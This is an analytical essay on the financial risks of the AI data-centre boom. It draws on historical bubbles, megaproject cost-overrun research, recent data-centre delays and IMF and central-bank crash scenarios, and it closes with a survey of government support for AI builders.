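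Brunnermeier and Schnabel (2014) reviewed 400 years of bubbles and found that the harm depended less on the type of asset than on how people paid for it. Crises were worst when lending boomed, investors had borrowed heavily and financial institutions joined in the buying. A review of Quinn and Turner's book *Boom and Bust* by the Society of Professional Economists (2020) makes a similar distinction and places railways and dotcoms among the less damaging bubbles. Housing bubbles may be so dangerous mainly because families and banks nearly always buy houses with debt. If so, the data centre boom could become more dangerous as borrowing grows. However, *Speculative Bubbles in History* (Quinn and Turner, 2016) lists the question of why bubbles often lead to recessions among the field's unresolved debates.

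### The booms that nobody remembers

Lists of famous booms make failure look more likely than it is, because people remember the booms that failed. Historians seldom mention Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, which *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) calls huge, wildly speculative and profitable. Share prices collapsed at first, but the lines opened and made money. Railway investment peaked at about 2% of GDP, which is closer to AI's share today than the 7% of the 1840s.

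That success also did harm, because investors in the 1840s remembered that prices had recovered last time and kept paying for construction when their shares fell. The British economy was also in a depression for much of 1837–1842, so a boom can be profitable for investors and still be followed by several bad years for the economy.

Cloud computing is a more recent example. The hyperscalers' spending grew several-fold between 2015 and 2022, then dipped slightly in 2023 without a crash, and hardly anyone considers the buildout a mania.

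Jordà and colleagues have the same problem, because they count a price rise as a bubble only if a crash followed. They got similar results when they dropped that condition, which reduces the problem, but every case in their sample still ended in a recession. Wang and Chen cite research that avoids some of this bias by selecting cases based on sharp rises in an industry's share prices. Such rises made a crash more likely but didn't necessarily lower average returns. A fair estimate of the risk from AI should therefore be higher than for an ordinary industry, but well below the 100% that the BIS's four examples might suggest.

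### Which precedent fits AI?

Until recently, the AI boom looked different from all three booms in the table because its largest builders paid mostly from their own profits. By July 2026, *AI and the global economy* had described the investment surge as "increasingly debt-financed", though the hyperscalers still fund most of their capital spending without new borrowing.

The best precedent for the AI boom depends on the builder. Microsoft has large profits from other businesses, which no railway in the 1840s had. A developer that borrows to build for one loss-making lab is much more like the Northern Pacific, because it has to keep refinancing until the customers arrive. Both kinds of builder could be hurt if they overestimate demand, as telecom companies did.

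A lesser-known British railway boom in the 1860s may be the closest match for the newer AI financing. It added about as much track as the mania of the 1840s. Odlyzko (2022) explains in *The railway mania of the 1860s* that companies raised huge sums "by stealth", using new financial arrangements, opaque accounts and looser regulation. Today's special-purpose vehicles and guarantees also make it hard to see who owes what. The 1860s boom ended in the crash of 1866, when the London finance house Overend, Gurney failed.

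If AI borrowing keeps growing, the most useful lesson from 1873 is to watch how soon lenders might have to repay their own creditors and investors. Jay Cooke's bank couldn't wait for prices to recover, though life insurers often can.

None of these comparisons holds for how long the assets last. British railways took about eleven years to return to their 1845 revenue per mile, and their track was still usable by then. In the earlier example of $1 trillion of AI investment, the chips would be gone after eleven years and the buildings would have about $180 billion of value left. Even if demand eventually reached the level the builders expected, they would have to replace the chips to benefit from it.

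Lenders are also in a worse position than they were with railways. A lender who took over a bankrupt railway could run trains on it or wait for a buyer, but idle chips become nearly worthless within a few years at most.

A glut of chips would clear faster than a glut of railway track because chips have shorter lives. If builders stopped replacing old chips, capacity would shrink within a few years and rents could recover, whereas spare track held down railway profits for a decade. An AI bust might therefore be shorter than the railway bust, but it would leave less behind. The buildings, the power lines and what people had learned about making AI models would probably last longest.

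## What does the record of very large projects say about cost, delay and stopping?

A builder can lose money even if the AI boom turns out well, because its own site may cost too much or open too late. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at the University of Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen. His database holds about 16,000 of them. More than nine in ten went over budget, finished late or both, and fewer than one in a hundred met their targets for cost, time and benefits, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

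### Overruns by type of project

The table combines two samples from the database. The cost and delay figures come from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian dam. The benefit figures come from *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021), which covers 2,062 public projects in 104 countries and compares use in the first year, such as the number of train passengers, with the forecast.

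| Type | Average cost overrun | Average delay | Projects | Benefits against forecast (projects) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear plants | 122% | 65% | 191 | No figure |
| Hydroelectric dams | 96% | 42% | 274 | −11% (84 dams of all kinds) |
| Rail | 41% | 48% | 308 | −34% (74) |
| Coal, oil and gas plants | 31% | 36% | 124 | −6% (23 power plants of all kinds) |
| Roads | 24% | 20% | 963 | −4% (532) |
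| Wind farms | 13% | 22% | 53 | No figure |
| Transmission lines | 8% | 8% | 50 | No figure |
| Solar farms | 1% | 0% | 39 | No figure |

The average overruns are larger than the typical project's. Half of the hydroelectric dams ran over by 32% or less, but about a tenth ran over by at least 207%, which raised the average.

Cost overruns on IT projects are even more extreme. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) found that, among large overruns, one ten times as large is at least a tenth as common. The average overrun therefore never stabilises as more projects are added, because one new overrun can outweigh all the earlier ones.

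Other researchers have found a similar ranking for energy projects. The Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) put the average nuclear cost overrun at 102.5%. Some studies of transport projects report much smaller overruns than Flyvbjerg found. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average of 16.5%, with individual projects ranging from 40% under budget to 164% over. James Odeck's 2004 study found an average of only 7.9%, according to *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013).

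### Optimism, misrepresentation and honest error

Flyvbjerg mainly blames optimism, where planners sincerely underestimate how much can go wrong, and strategic misrepresentation, where they deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits to win approval. "Any idiot can make a project look good on paper," he told Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*. He argues that honest errors would include overestimates of cost as well as underestimates, and would shrink as planners learned, but the bias in his data has stayed constant for 86 years.

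Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, Flyvbjerg's best-known critics, say there is no evidence that delusion and deception are the main causes of cost overruns, TransportXtra reported. They think costs rise mostly because projects change as they develop. Flyvbjerg's *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) replies that planners keep underestimating how much projects will change, so the changes are only an intermediate step between that bias and the overrun.

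The critics also object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from the budget at approval. Suppose a government approves a railway at $1 billion, adds stations, signs contracts for $1.3 billion and finally pays $1.4 billion. The overrun is 40% from the approval but only 8% from the contracts. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) defends using the approval figure because the aim is to find out whether decision-makers had accurate information. That seems right for a lender deciding whether to fund a data centre, though a lender judging the contractor would want to measure from the contracts.

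A third possible cause, which Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge in discussing the limits of their data, is choosing projects because their estimates are low. Suppose ten sites would each cost $10 billion, and honest planners' estimates are wrong by up to 20% in either direction. A company that builds the three cheapest on paper will tend to pick those with the largest underestimates, and will overspend by about 15% on average. Overruns can therefore be persistent and one-sided even if no planner is biased. This could explain a good part of the overrun on roads, but not a dam that costs three times its budget.

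The benefit figures show that people used the projects less than planners expected, but that doesn't make the projects worthless. With the average cost overrun of 39% and the average benefit shortfall of 6%, a project that promised $3 of benefits for each dollar spent would still deliver about $2.

### A forecast for an imaginary campus

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference-class forecasting. The forecaster finds similar finished projects, looks at how far they overran, and adjusts the new budget to match, without trying to predict what will go wrong. The size of the adjustment depends on how much risk the funder accepts. A $10 billion hydroelectric dam would need a budget of $13.2 billion for an even chance of having enough, and roughly $31 billion for a 90% chance. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite a test on real projects in which the method gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

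Applying it to an AI campus requires several reference classes. Suppose a campus costs $40 billion, should take two years to build, and includes its own gas plant. The figure for buildings comes from Flyvbjerg and Bester.

| Part | Budget | Reference class | Average overrun | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and servers | $24bn | None (fixed price assumed) | 0% | $24.00bn |
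| Buildings and cooling | $10bn | 24 buildings | 36% | $13.60bn |
| Gas plant | $5bn | 124 coal, oil and gas plants | 31% | $6.55bn |
| Grid connection | $1bn | 50 transmission projects | 8% | $1.08bn |
| Total | $40bn | | 13% | $45.23bn |

Delay could cost as much again. Nine in ten data centres finish late, by 34% on average, according to Atif Ansar of Oxford in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*. Ansar isn't a neutral source, because he co-founded Foresight Works, a company that argues from its research that less optimistic forecasts would help keep projects on track. A 34% delay would add eight months. If the chips arrived on the original date and lasted five years, they would lose $3.2 billion of value before they could be used. Losing an 8% return on the $40 billion over those months would add up to $2.1 billion. The builder could avoid much of this loss by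 postponing the chips or sending them to another site.

The estimated overrun depends heavily on the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that projects do best when they are fast and modular, like solar farms, where crews install the same panel thousands of times. A campus of identical halls has some of that advantage, because workers learn from the first hall, which can earn rent while they build the second. If the halls overran by 1%, as solar farms do, the total overrun would fall from 13% to about 4%. The total would rise to 24% if the campus built a nuclear plant instead of a gas plant for the same budget.

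I expect data centre halls to fall between solar farms and ordinary buildings, since their design is repeated but companies keep changing it for new chips. The IT figures are probably a poor guide, because building a data centre mostly involves installing finished hardware.

Power is harder to treat as a module. Transmission lines have a good record once construction starts, but much of the delay comes earlier, while developers wait for permission and equipment. Overruns measured from the decision to build can leave out that wait entirely.

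An AI campus may be new as a whole, but builders have put up many gas plants and concrete halls before. Developers may still object that these campuses have no precedent. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) describe a general tendency among planners to see their own projects as unique, and suspect that it makes projects perform worse.

### Washington's five reactors

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, is an example of a builder whose demand forecast failed during a long project. It started work on one nuclear plant in 1971 and on four more in 1975 because it expected the Pacific Northwest to need far more electricity. It had borrowed in 1974 for preliminary work on the last two, Projects 4 and 5, although many utilities were reluctant to commit to paying for them (Financial History (2022)). In June 1976 the head of Bonneville,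 the federal agency that sold power to the region's utilities, warned the utilities that the agency might not be able to meet their needs by mid-1983.

The expected growth in demand didn't come. A reactor can take a decade to build, and over that time a small error in the forecast growth rate becomes a large error in forecast demand. For illustration, demand growing at 7% a year almost doubles in ten years, while at 2% it rises by 22%. Costs also ran far over budget. In 1982 the consortium cancelled Projects 4 and 5 and halted two others.

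Lenders still had the utilities' promise to pay for Projects 4 and 5. In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that many of the utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise, and that the agreement imposed no duty to pay for a terminated project. The utilities stopped paying, and the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest municipal default in US history at the time. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. Only one of the five plants opened, in 1984. The region's electricity customers will be paying for unfinished plants until 2044, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. These are presumably the two halted plants, whose bonds did not default.

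AI lenders are unlikely to lose in quite this way, because companies plainly have the authority to sign leases. But a tenant's promise can still depend on the developer finishing the building. Anthropic may be able to leave a $45 billion deal with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't fund its West Virginia site or misses the delivery deadline, according to iNews24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026). A delay could therefore cost the lenders the rent they were relying on.

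### When finishing a bad project makes sense

Lock-in means stopping has become expensive. Escalation of commitment means putting more money into a failing project because of what one has already invested. The two are easy to confuse because both end with a company completing a project it regrets.

Suppose a developer has spent $10 billion on a $20 billion campus and can recover none of it. If the finished campus would be worth $12 billion, the developer should finish, because the remaining work costs only $10 billion. If the campus would be worth only $8 billion, the developer should stop, unless cancelling contracts would cost more than the $2 billion it would lose by finishing. With a $3 billion cancellation cost, for example, it should still finish. A developer who faced no such penalty and finished the $8 billion campus anyway, to avoid "wasting" the first $10 billion, would be escalating.

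In experiments, people often continue with something because they have already spent money on it. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked students whether a company should spend the last tenth of a research budget on a plane when a rival already sold a better one. About 85% of those told that the company had already spent the rest on the plane said yes, against 17% of those told of no earlier spending. Arkes and Blumer also gave randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets a discount, and those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. The effect doesn't always appear, though. When Nava Ashraf, James Berry and Jesse Shapiro sold water disinfectant in Zambia at randomly varied prices, households that paid more were no more likely to use it.

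Evidence from companies is more relevant but harder to interpret. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that banks whose senior managers left later wrote off more bad loans. New managers may have been more willing to admit their predecessors' mistakes, but the old managers may also have lost their jobs because of bad loans.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues note in their reply to critics that the real decision on a large project, and the point of no return, often comes long before formal approval. AI companies should find it easier to stop than Washington's utilities did, because a data center campus can earn rent with only three of its eight halls finished, while a partly built reactor produces no electricity.

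### AI sites in 2025 and 2026

Semafor, citing research by the data firm Sightline Climate, reported that of 110 data-centre projects due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their dates. So at most 64% opened on the original schedule. Ansar found a much worse record, with nine in ten projects late, perhaps because he counts smaller delays.

Sightline Climate (2026) counted at least 16 gigawatts of data center capacity due to open worldwide in 2026, across roughly 140 projects. Only about 5 gigawatts were under construction early in the year, and Sightline expected 30–50% of the total to miss the year's end. The 8–11 gigawatts that would still open exceed the record of nearly six set in 2025, as reported in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so widespread delays are compatible with record growth.

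News outlets turned this estimate into a claim that half of US data centres due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), who work for SemiAnalysis, a seller of data-centre forecasts, dispute this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They say that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. The firm's forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. They argue that most of the "late" capacity was never realistic. One developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus, with the first part due in 2026, but satellite images show no construction and its website offers little beyond a contact button.

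This is much the same disagreement as the one over Flyvbjerg's starting point. A large share of AI capacity is late if delay is measured from the press release, but much less is late if it is measured from when the developer has land, power and permits. The later starting point is more useful for predicting how much compute will exist, while the earlier one matters to anyone who lent or invested based on an announcement.

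Data center cancellations are rising. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026. A separate count, reported by the Financial Times and repeated by iNews24, found that at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval that year by October. That count combines the three outcomes, so it can't be used to calculate a cancellation rate.

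Power is the most common obstacle. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that a grid connection now takes seven to ten years in several cities. Latitude Media (2026) reported that a quarter of the projects due in 2026 had not disclosed a power source. Companies that build their own power plants also face a wait, because several big equipment makers have sold out their main product lines three to four years ahead. One small transformer part takes three to five years to arrive. Construction executives also told reporters that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters, though Oracle and SB Energy say their sites for OpenAI are on schedule (Tom's Hardware).

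An Oracle campus in New Mexico ran into several of these problems. Its developers planned two gas plants, failed to get permits in time and switched to fuel cells in April 2026. The fuel cells still need a new pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross public land. Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027 and was still keeping to its dates in October, but SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029. This seems to be the site behind the $18 billion loan that banks struggled to sell, so buyers may have worried about the pipeline as well as about holding too much Oracle debt.

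A site in New Jersey had a milder problem. Its developer, DataOne, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months using prefabricated parts, and SemiAnalysis estimates that it took ten or eleven. That is still very fast for the industry, and the overrun of at least 150% mainly reflects how short the original schedule was.

Most cancelled projects had not ordered equipment, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. This is consistent with lock-in, since stopping is cheap at that stage, but weak projects would also fail early without it. Half-built campuses would provide a better test if rents fell. Shortages make stopping cheaper for now, because other builders want the same chips and places in the equipment queue. In a glut, those would be worth much less, and builders would have more reason to finish sites that nobody needed.

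## How far would a fall in AI investment spread through the economy?

If AI investment fell sharply, lower household spending would probably cause most of the damage to the US economy, and reduced data centre construction would cause a smaller share. Chip makers in Asia would lose orders, and businesses unrelated to AI might find it harder to borrow.

### From a share sale to a refused loan

Share prices would probably fall first, because investors can sell in a day, while a builder with a half-finished campus may take years to stop. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF managing director Georgieva (2026) lists several possible triggers, including disappointing revenue at AI developers, a cyberattack or an alarming incident involving an advanced model.

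Events outside the AI industry might trigger a fall in AI investment. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, warn that higher government bond yields could push down the value of AI companies. Investors who can earn more on safe bonds will pay less for distant profits. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 today to an investor who wants an 8% return, but about $42 to one who wants 9%.

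Households that own shares would then feel poorer and spend less. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed about a quarter of US growth in 2024 to rising household wealth, including the value of homes. So growth could slow even if share prices only stopped rising.

Builders would also cancel orders. Suppose they cut their yearly capital spending by $400 billion, half of what Moody's expects six companies to spend in 2026. If half of the cut came from imported equipment, US output would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP, and foreign suppliers would lose the other $200 billion.

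Credit losses could spread the damage to companies with no link to AI. If a bank with $100 of loans and $10 of capital loses $1 it lent to a data centre, it has $99 of loans and $9 of capital left. At the same ratio, that capital supports only $90 of loans, so the bank may have to cut its other lending by $9. A bank with capital to spare can absorb the loss and keep lending, as most large US banks probably could.

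Many private credit funds have promised to lend whenever their borrowers ask. Vamvakidis and Wu point out that borrowers could draw on these promises just as the funds run short of cash, leaving less credit for the companies that need it most. A packaging company that has never invested in AI could be refused a loan because a data-centre developer had drawn on its own credit line first. If the packaging company then laid off staff, those workers would spend less too.

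### What households would stop spending

Gita Gopinath, a former top IMF official, estimated that a crash like the dot-com bust would cost US households $20 trillion and the rest of the world $15 trillion, according to Spoken Goods' *The Indicator from Planet Money* (2025). The US loss is roughly 70% of the country's 2024 GDP, India Weekly reported.

If households spent three cents less a year for each dollar they lost, their spending would fall by $600 billion, or 1.9% of US output of about $32 trillion. The table also shows a smaller loss of about $13 trillion, based on the Econbrowser blog post *What If?*, which applied a 26% fall to the roughly $51 trillion that households held in shares and mutual funds.

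| Spending cut per dollar lost | After a $13tn loss | After a $20tn loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 cents | $265bn (0.8% of GDP) | $400bn (1.3%) |
| 3 cents | $400bn (1.2%) | $600bn (1.9%) |
| 4 cents | $530bn (1.7%) | $800bn (2.5%) |

Both losses are meant to represent a repeat of the dot-com crash, but Gopinath's comparison is with a market that fell by 50–60% over two years. The choice of loss matters about as much as the assumed cut in spending per dollar lost. Spending falls by $400 billion with either the larger loss and a cut of two cents per dollar or the smaller loss and a cut of three cents.

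Published estimates imply that households cut spending by closer to four cents than two for each dollar of wealth they lose. Gopinath expected consumption growth to fall by 3.5 percentage points. If households account for about two-thirds of US output, that is around $750 billion, or 3.7 cents per dollar lost. In an article republished by The Nightly as *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession*, The Economist calculated that a dot-com-sized fall would reduce household net worth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP. With net worth at around $175 trillion, that is about 3.5 cents per dollar. These estimates aren't really independent, though, since both probably rely on similar rules of thumb.

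The true figure could be lower. Rich households own most shares and can keep spending when prices fall, and many never spent their recent gains. People also take time to adjust their spending, so a quick recovery in share prices would prevent much of the damage. Some of the lost spending would have gone on imports anyway.

A given percentage fall in share prices now destroys much more wealth relative to the economy than it did in 2001. US shares are worth 226% of GDP, up from 132% in 2001, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). A 30% fall would erase wealth equal to 68% of GDP, compared with 40% in 2001.

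### What official and independent scenarios predict

The IMF published its latest scenarios in October in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Its main forecast is for world growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, and assumes that the AI boom will moderate, according to Kurtenbach's *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In the crash scenario, AI's productivity and profits disappoint investors, investment shrinks and asset prices fall suddenly. World GDP is 1.1% lower by 2028 and US output 1.8% lower, according to 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026).

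| Forecaster | Assumed shock | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMF, October 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit | World growth 0.4 points lower |
| IMF, October 2026 | AI disappoints, and investment and asset prices fall sharply | World GDP 1.1% lower by 2028, US output 1.8% lower |
| Gopinath, December 2025 | Dot-com-sized crash | US growth about 2 points lower |
| Gopinath, May 2026 | Dot-com-sized crash | US GDP about 2.5 points lower |
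| The Economist | Dot-com-sized crash | US household spending lower by 1.6% of GDP |
| BIS, June 2026 | AI's productivity is half as high and investors withdraw some financing | The AI industry's surplus can turn negative |

Most of these losses are measured against what would otherwise have happened, so the economy could still grow. The IMF expects US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. If the whole 1.8% loss came in a single year, growth would be about 0.5%. The loss in Gopinath's latest estimate, reported in Axios' *How global economic imbalances resemble an ancient parable* (2026), would push growth slightly below zero, which she described as a recession caused purely by lost wealth.

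凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that world growth would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028 in the IMF's crash scenario. This figure and the 1.1% fall in GDP can both be right if the boom first lifts output slightly above the main forecast in 2027. World growth would probably still be around 2%. The IMF stresses that the scenario is not a forecast and doesn't say how likely it is.

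The IMF's estimated US loss is about $580 billion. That is slightly less than the $600 billion by which spending would fall if people cut three cents for every dollar of a $20 trillion loss in wealth, even though the IMF's figure also includes lost investment. The IMF probably assumed a smaller fall in share prices than Gopinath did, or more help from interest-rate cuts. Its scenario is also harsher than its 2025 one, so the larger loss doesn't by itself show that the world economy has become more fragile.

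The BIS measured the AI industry's finances, so its result is weak evidence about GDP. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) offer better evidence on how trouble could spread. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that AI financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque, and was linking markets in ways that make several problems more likely to occur at once. In its November review, the ECB judged that euro-area banks have little to lose directly from a fall in AI assets, but could suffer through their strong links with funds and other non-banks.

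### Very large share listings

The ECB's review also includes a special feature on financial-stability risks from very large share listings and passive investing. Passive funds copy a share index, so they generally have to buy a company when the index adds it, whatever its price.

Suppose an AI lab goes public at a valuation of $1 trillion and joins an index in which passive funds own a fifth of every company. If the index counted all of the lab's shares, the funds would need to buy $200 billion of them, partly by selling shares in other companies. Many indexes count only shares that are free to trade. If a tenth of the lab's shares were free to trade, the funds would buy $20 billion at first and more as early investors became able to sell.

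If an AI lab listed its shares on a stock exchange, a fall in its value would reach people who had never chosen to invest in AI, such as a teacher with an ordinary retirement fund. At the moment, private investors and technology companies would take most of that loss. But a listing could also make the lab safer, because money from selling shares doesn't have to be repaid and a listed company must publish accounts that lenders can check.

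### Chip exporters and foreign shareholders

AI investment has greatly benefited the Asian economies that supply the hardware, according to *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits* (Shalal and Wee, 2026). South Korea's exports in September were over 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, 凤凰网 reported. These exports have hidden weak consumption across much of the region.

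If a country's AI equipment exports equalled 10% of its GDP and imported parts made up half of their value, a halving of orders would cut the country's output by about 2.5%, not counting the effect of laid-off workers spending less. Export income would drop further if chip prices also fell, which seems likely for memory chips because scarcity has raised their prices so much.

These exporters would have few other places to sell. The US and China account for over three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, according to Kurtenbach's account of the IMF report. World growth has also become more concentrated, with 32 countries now producing 95% of it, down from 54 in April. Georgieva has described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg" (Wilkins (2026), in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy*).

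Foreign investors own about $18 trillion of US shares, according to The Economist. Mishra (2026) reported in *Gita Gopinath Warns Of $15 Trillion Global Loss* that their exposure is twice as high as in the dot-com era. A 50–60% fall in those shares would cost them $9–11 trillion, so Gopinath's $15 trillion estimate for the rest of the world probably includes other losses or is based on a larger value for foreign holdings.

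Changes in the dollar's value could reduce or increase these losses. If US shares fall by 30% and the dollar rises by 10% against the euro, a European who held €100 of them has €77 left. If the dollar falls by 10% instead, only €63 is left. Investors rushed into dollars after the 2008 crisis, but Gopinath advises forecasters to test a fall in the dollar, and the dollar weakens in the IMF's crash scenario. A weaker dollar would at least help poorer countries that have borrowed in dollars.

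Trade could spread the damage further. If Americans bought less, more of China's manufactured goods would go to Europe and the rest of Asia, where producers already complain about them. The Economist expected a stronger protectionist backlash, according to the Bunbury Herald's *How markets could topple the global economy*.

### Would it be like 2001?

The dot-com crash led to only a short, mild recession, and there are good reasons to expect something similar if AI investment falls. Large banks look able to absorb heavy losses on AI loans. The biggest builders are profitable, and Moody's chief credit officer, Atsi Sheth, says they entered this cycle with plenty of cash. Historically, stock bubbles have done much less harm than housing bubbles.

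Recent market falls give partial evidence of how far the damage would spread. Technology shares sold off worldwide in early November, and the Democrats' midterm victory added to the selling by raising fears of curbs on AI and data centres, according to Post Today's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026). Later that month, the Bank of England reported that repeated swings in expectations about AI earnings had made markets volatile, but that trouble had spread little from one market to another. This is encouraging, though none of those falls was close to the size of the dot-com crash.

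A fall in AI investment would also help some other businesses. The Bank of England thinks the boom's demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world. If data-centre builders borrowed less, a housebuilder might be able to borrow more cheaply.

The main difference from 2001 is that governments and central banks may be less able to help. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year. US government debt was a little over half of GDP then and is about 120% now. Major central banks have been raising rates because of inflation, which the IMF expects to average 4.7% worldwide this year.

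High rates leave central banks more room to cut than they had in the 2010s, when rates were often close to zero. An AI crash would also reduce inflation by weakening demand, which would normally make cuts easier. Cutting would be harder during an oil shock, because lower rates could make inflation worse while energy prices were rising. The war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*).

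Bonds may protect investors less this time, too. A pension fund with 60% of its money in shares and 40% in bonds loses 14% if shares fall by 30% and bonds rise by 10%. If bonds fall by 10% instead, it loses 22%. The IMF's April stability report found that frequent supply shocks had made bonds less likely to rise when shares fall, which makes indebted investors more likely to have to sell both at once.

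Banks outside the US may also be weaker than the large American ones. In the IMF's latest stress test, banks holding 22% of the world's banking assets ended up below their regulatory capital limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. The test simulated a severe general downturn, so an AI crash alone might do less damage.

An AI crash on its own would most likely leave the US with very weak growth or a mild recession. The economy is growing by 2.3% a year, and lost household spending and cancelled orders could together cut GDP by roughly 2–3%, before any help from lower interest rates. A deep recession seems to require a second shock, such as a sell-off in government bonds or a longer war. The IMF's main forecast assumes that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March. If they do, central banks should find it easier to respond to a crash later in 2027 than to one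 this winter.

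## What have governments staked, and would they rescue the builders?

If an AI crash threatened the wider economy, the US government would face pressure to cover some of the losses. It has put far less money into AI than companies have, and its officials have ruled out a rescue. In a severe crash, it would probably still support banks and bond markets, but it would be much less likely to save a single lab's investors.

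### Public money in the United States

| Kind of support | Example | Amount | Spent or announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tax relief | Immediate deduction for chips and servers | Perhaps $11bn a year in lasting value | Companies already receive it |
| Loans and guarantees | Energy Department loan to restart a reactor that will supply Microsoft | $1bn | Agreed in November 2025 |
| Shareholdings | Thirty deals, not all related to AI | $26.7bn | Announced, and only partly paid |
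| Land and power | Four federal sites offered for data centres | No reliable total | Offered in July 2025 |
| Government purchases | Pentagon contracts with four AI labs | Up to $800m | A ceiling set in July 2025 |
| State investment fund | Proposed public fund holding OpenAI shares | About $42bn of shares | Only proposed |

The tax figure is a rough calculation. A law passed in July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profit in the first year. A company that buys $1 billion of chips saves $210 million in federal tax at once, when it might otherwise save $42 million a year for five years. The total is the same, but getting the money early is worth about $29 million to a company that wants an 8% return. FactSet expects builders to spend $380 billion on processors and servers this year. If all of it qualified, the benefit would be about $11 billion. The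 rule also makes free cash flow look better while spending is growing. A loss-making lab gains little because it has no taxable profit to reduce.

US states often exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state $928 million in fiscal 2023. A builder exempt from a 6% sales tax would save $1.4 billion on $24 billion of chips, and a similar sum each time it replaced them.

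The shareholdings figure comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that tracks deals announced since January 2025. Its list includes minerals and energy companies that have little to do with data centres. Some of the money may never be paid. Stoll reported in *Trump Admin Eyes Government Stakes In 7 More Companies* that seven firms in the AI supply chain had signed only letters of intent, and that these deals would bring the government's portfolio to 30 companies. The tracker also lists 30 deals, so it may include those seven.

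*The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the best-known stake, 9.9% of the chip maker Intel, was worth $42 billion in July. The government had paid about $8.9 billion for it in August 2025, using money it had already awarded to Intel. The government's paper profit on Intel is larger than the announced cost of all thirty deals. But a court could rule that the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law behind the Intel deal, did not authorise it. Fortune (2026) reported that such a ruling would also cast doubt on the government's investments in companies such as IBM and GlobalFoundries.

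Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in AI labs too. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund" (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half. Neither plan had a legal mechanism (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By July the reported stake was 5% (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*), and in October Trump still said only that the government might take one (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Donated shares would cost taxpayers nothing, but they would give the government a financial reason to keep OpenAI from failing.

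All of this is small next to private spending. Even if the government paid the whole $26.7 billion, that would be about 3% of what Moody's expects six companies to invest this year. OpenAI and Anthropic could together receive up to $400 million from the Pentagon contracts, or 1.5% of what the two labs now earn in a quarter.

### The Gulf, Europe and China

Gulf governments invest more directly, through state funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX was a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns the AI company Humain. These governments would bear any losses on those investments, even if they never decided to rescue anyone. The funds may also be less dependable than they look, because they ultimately rely on oil and gas income. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz this year cut off the main export route for several Gulf states. The funds could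 have to reduce their AI investments just as other investors pull out.

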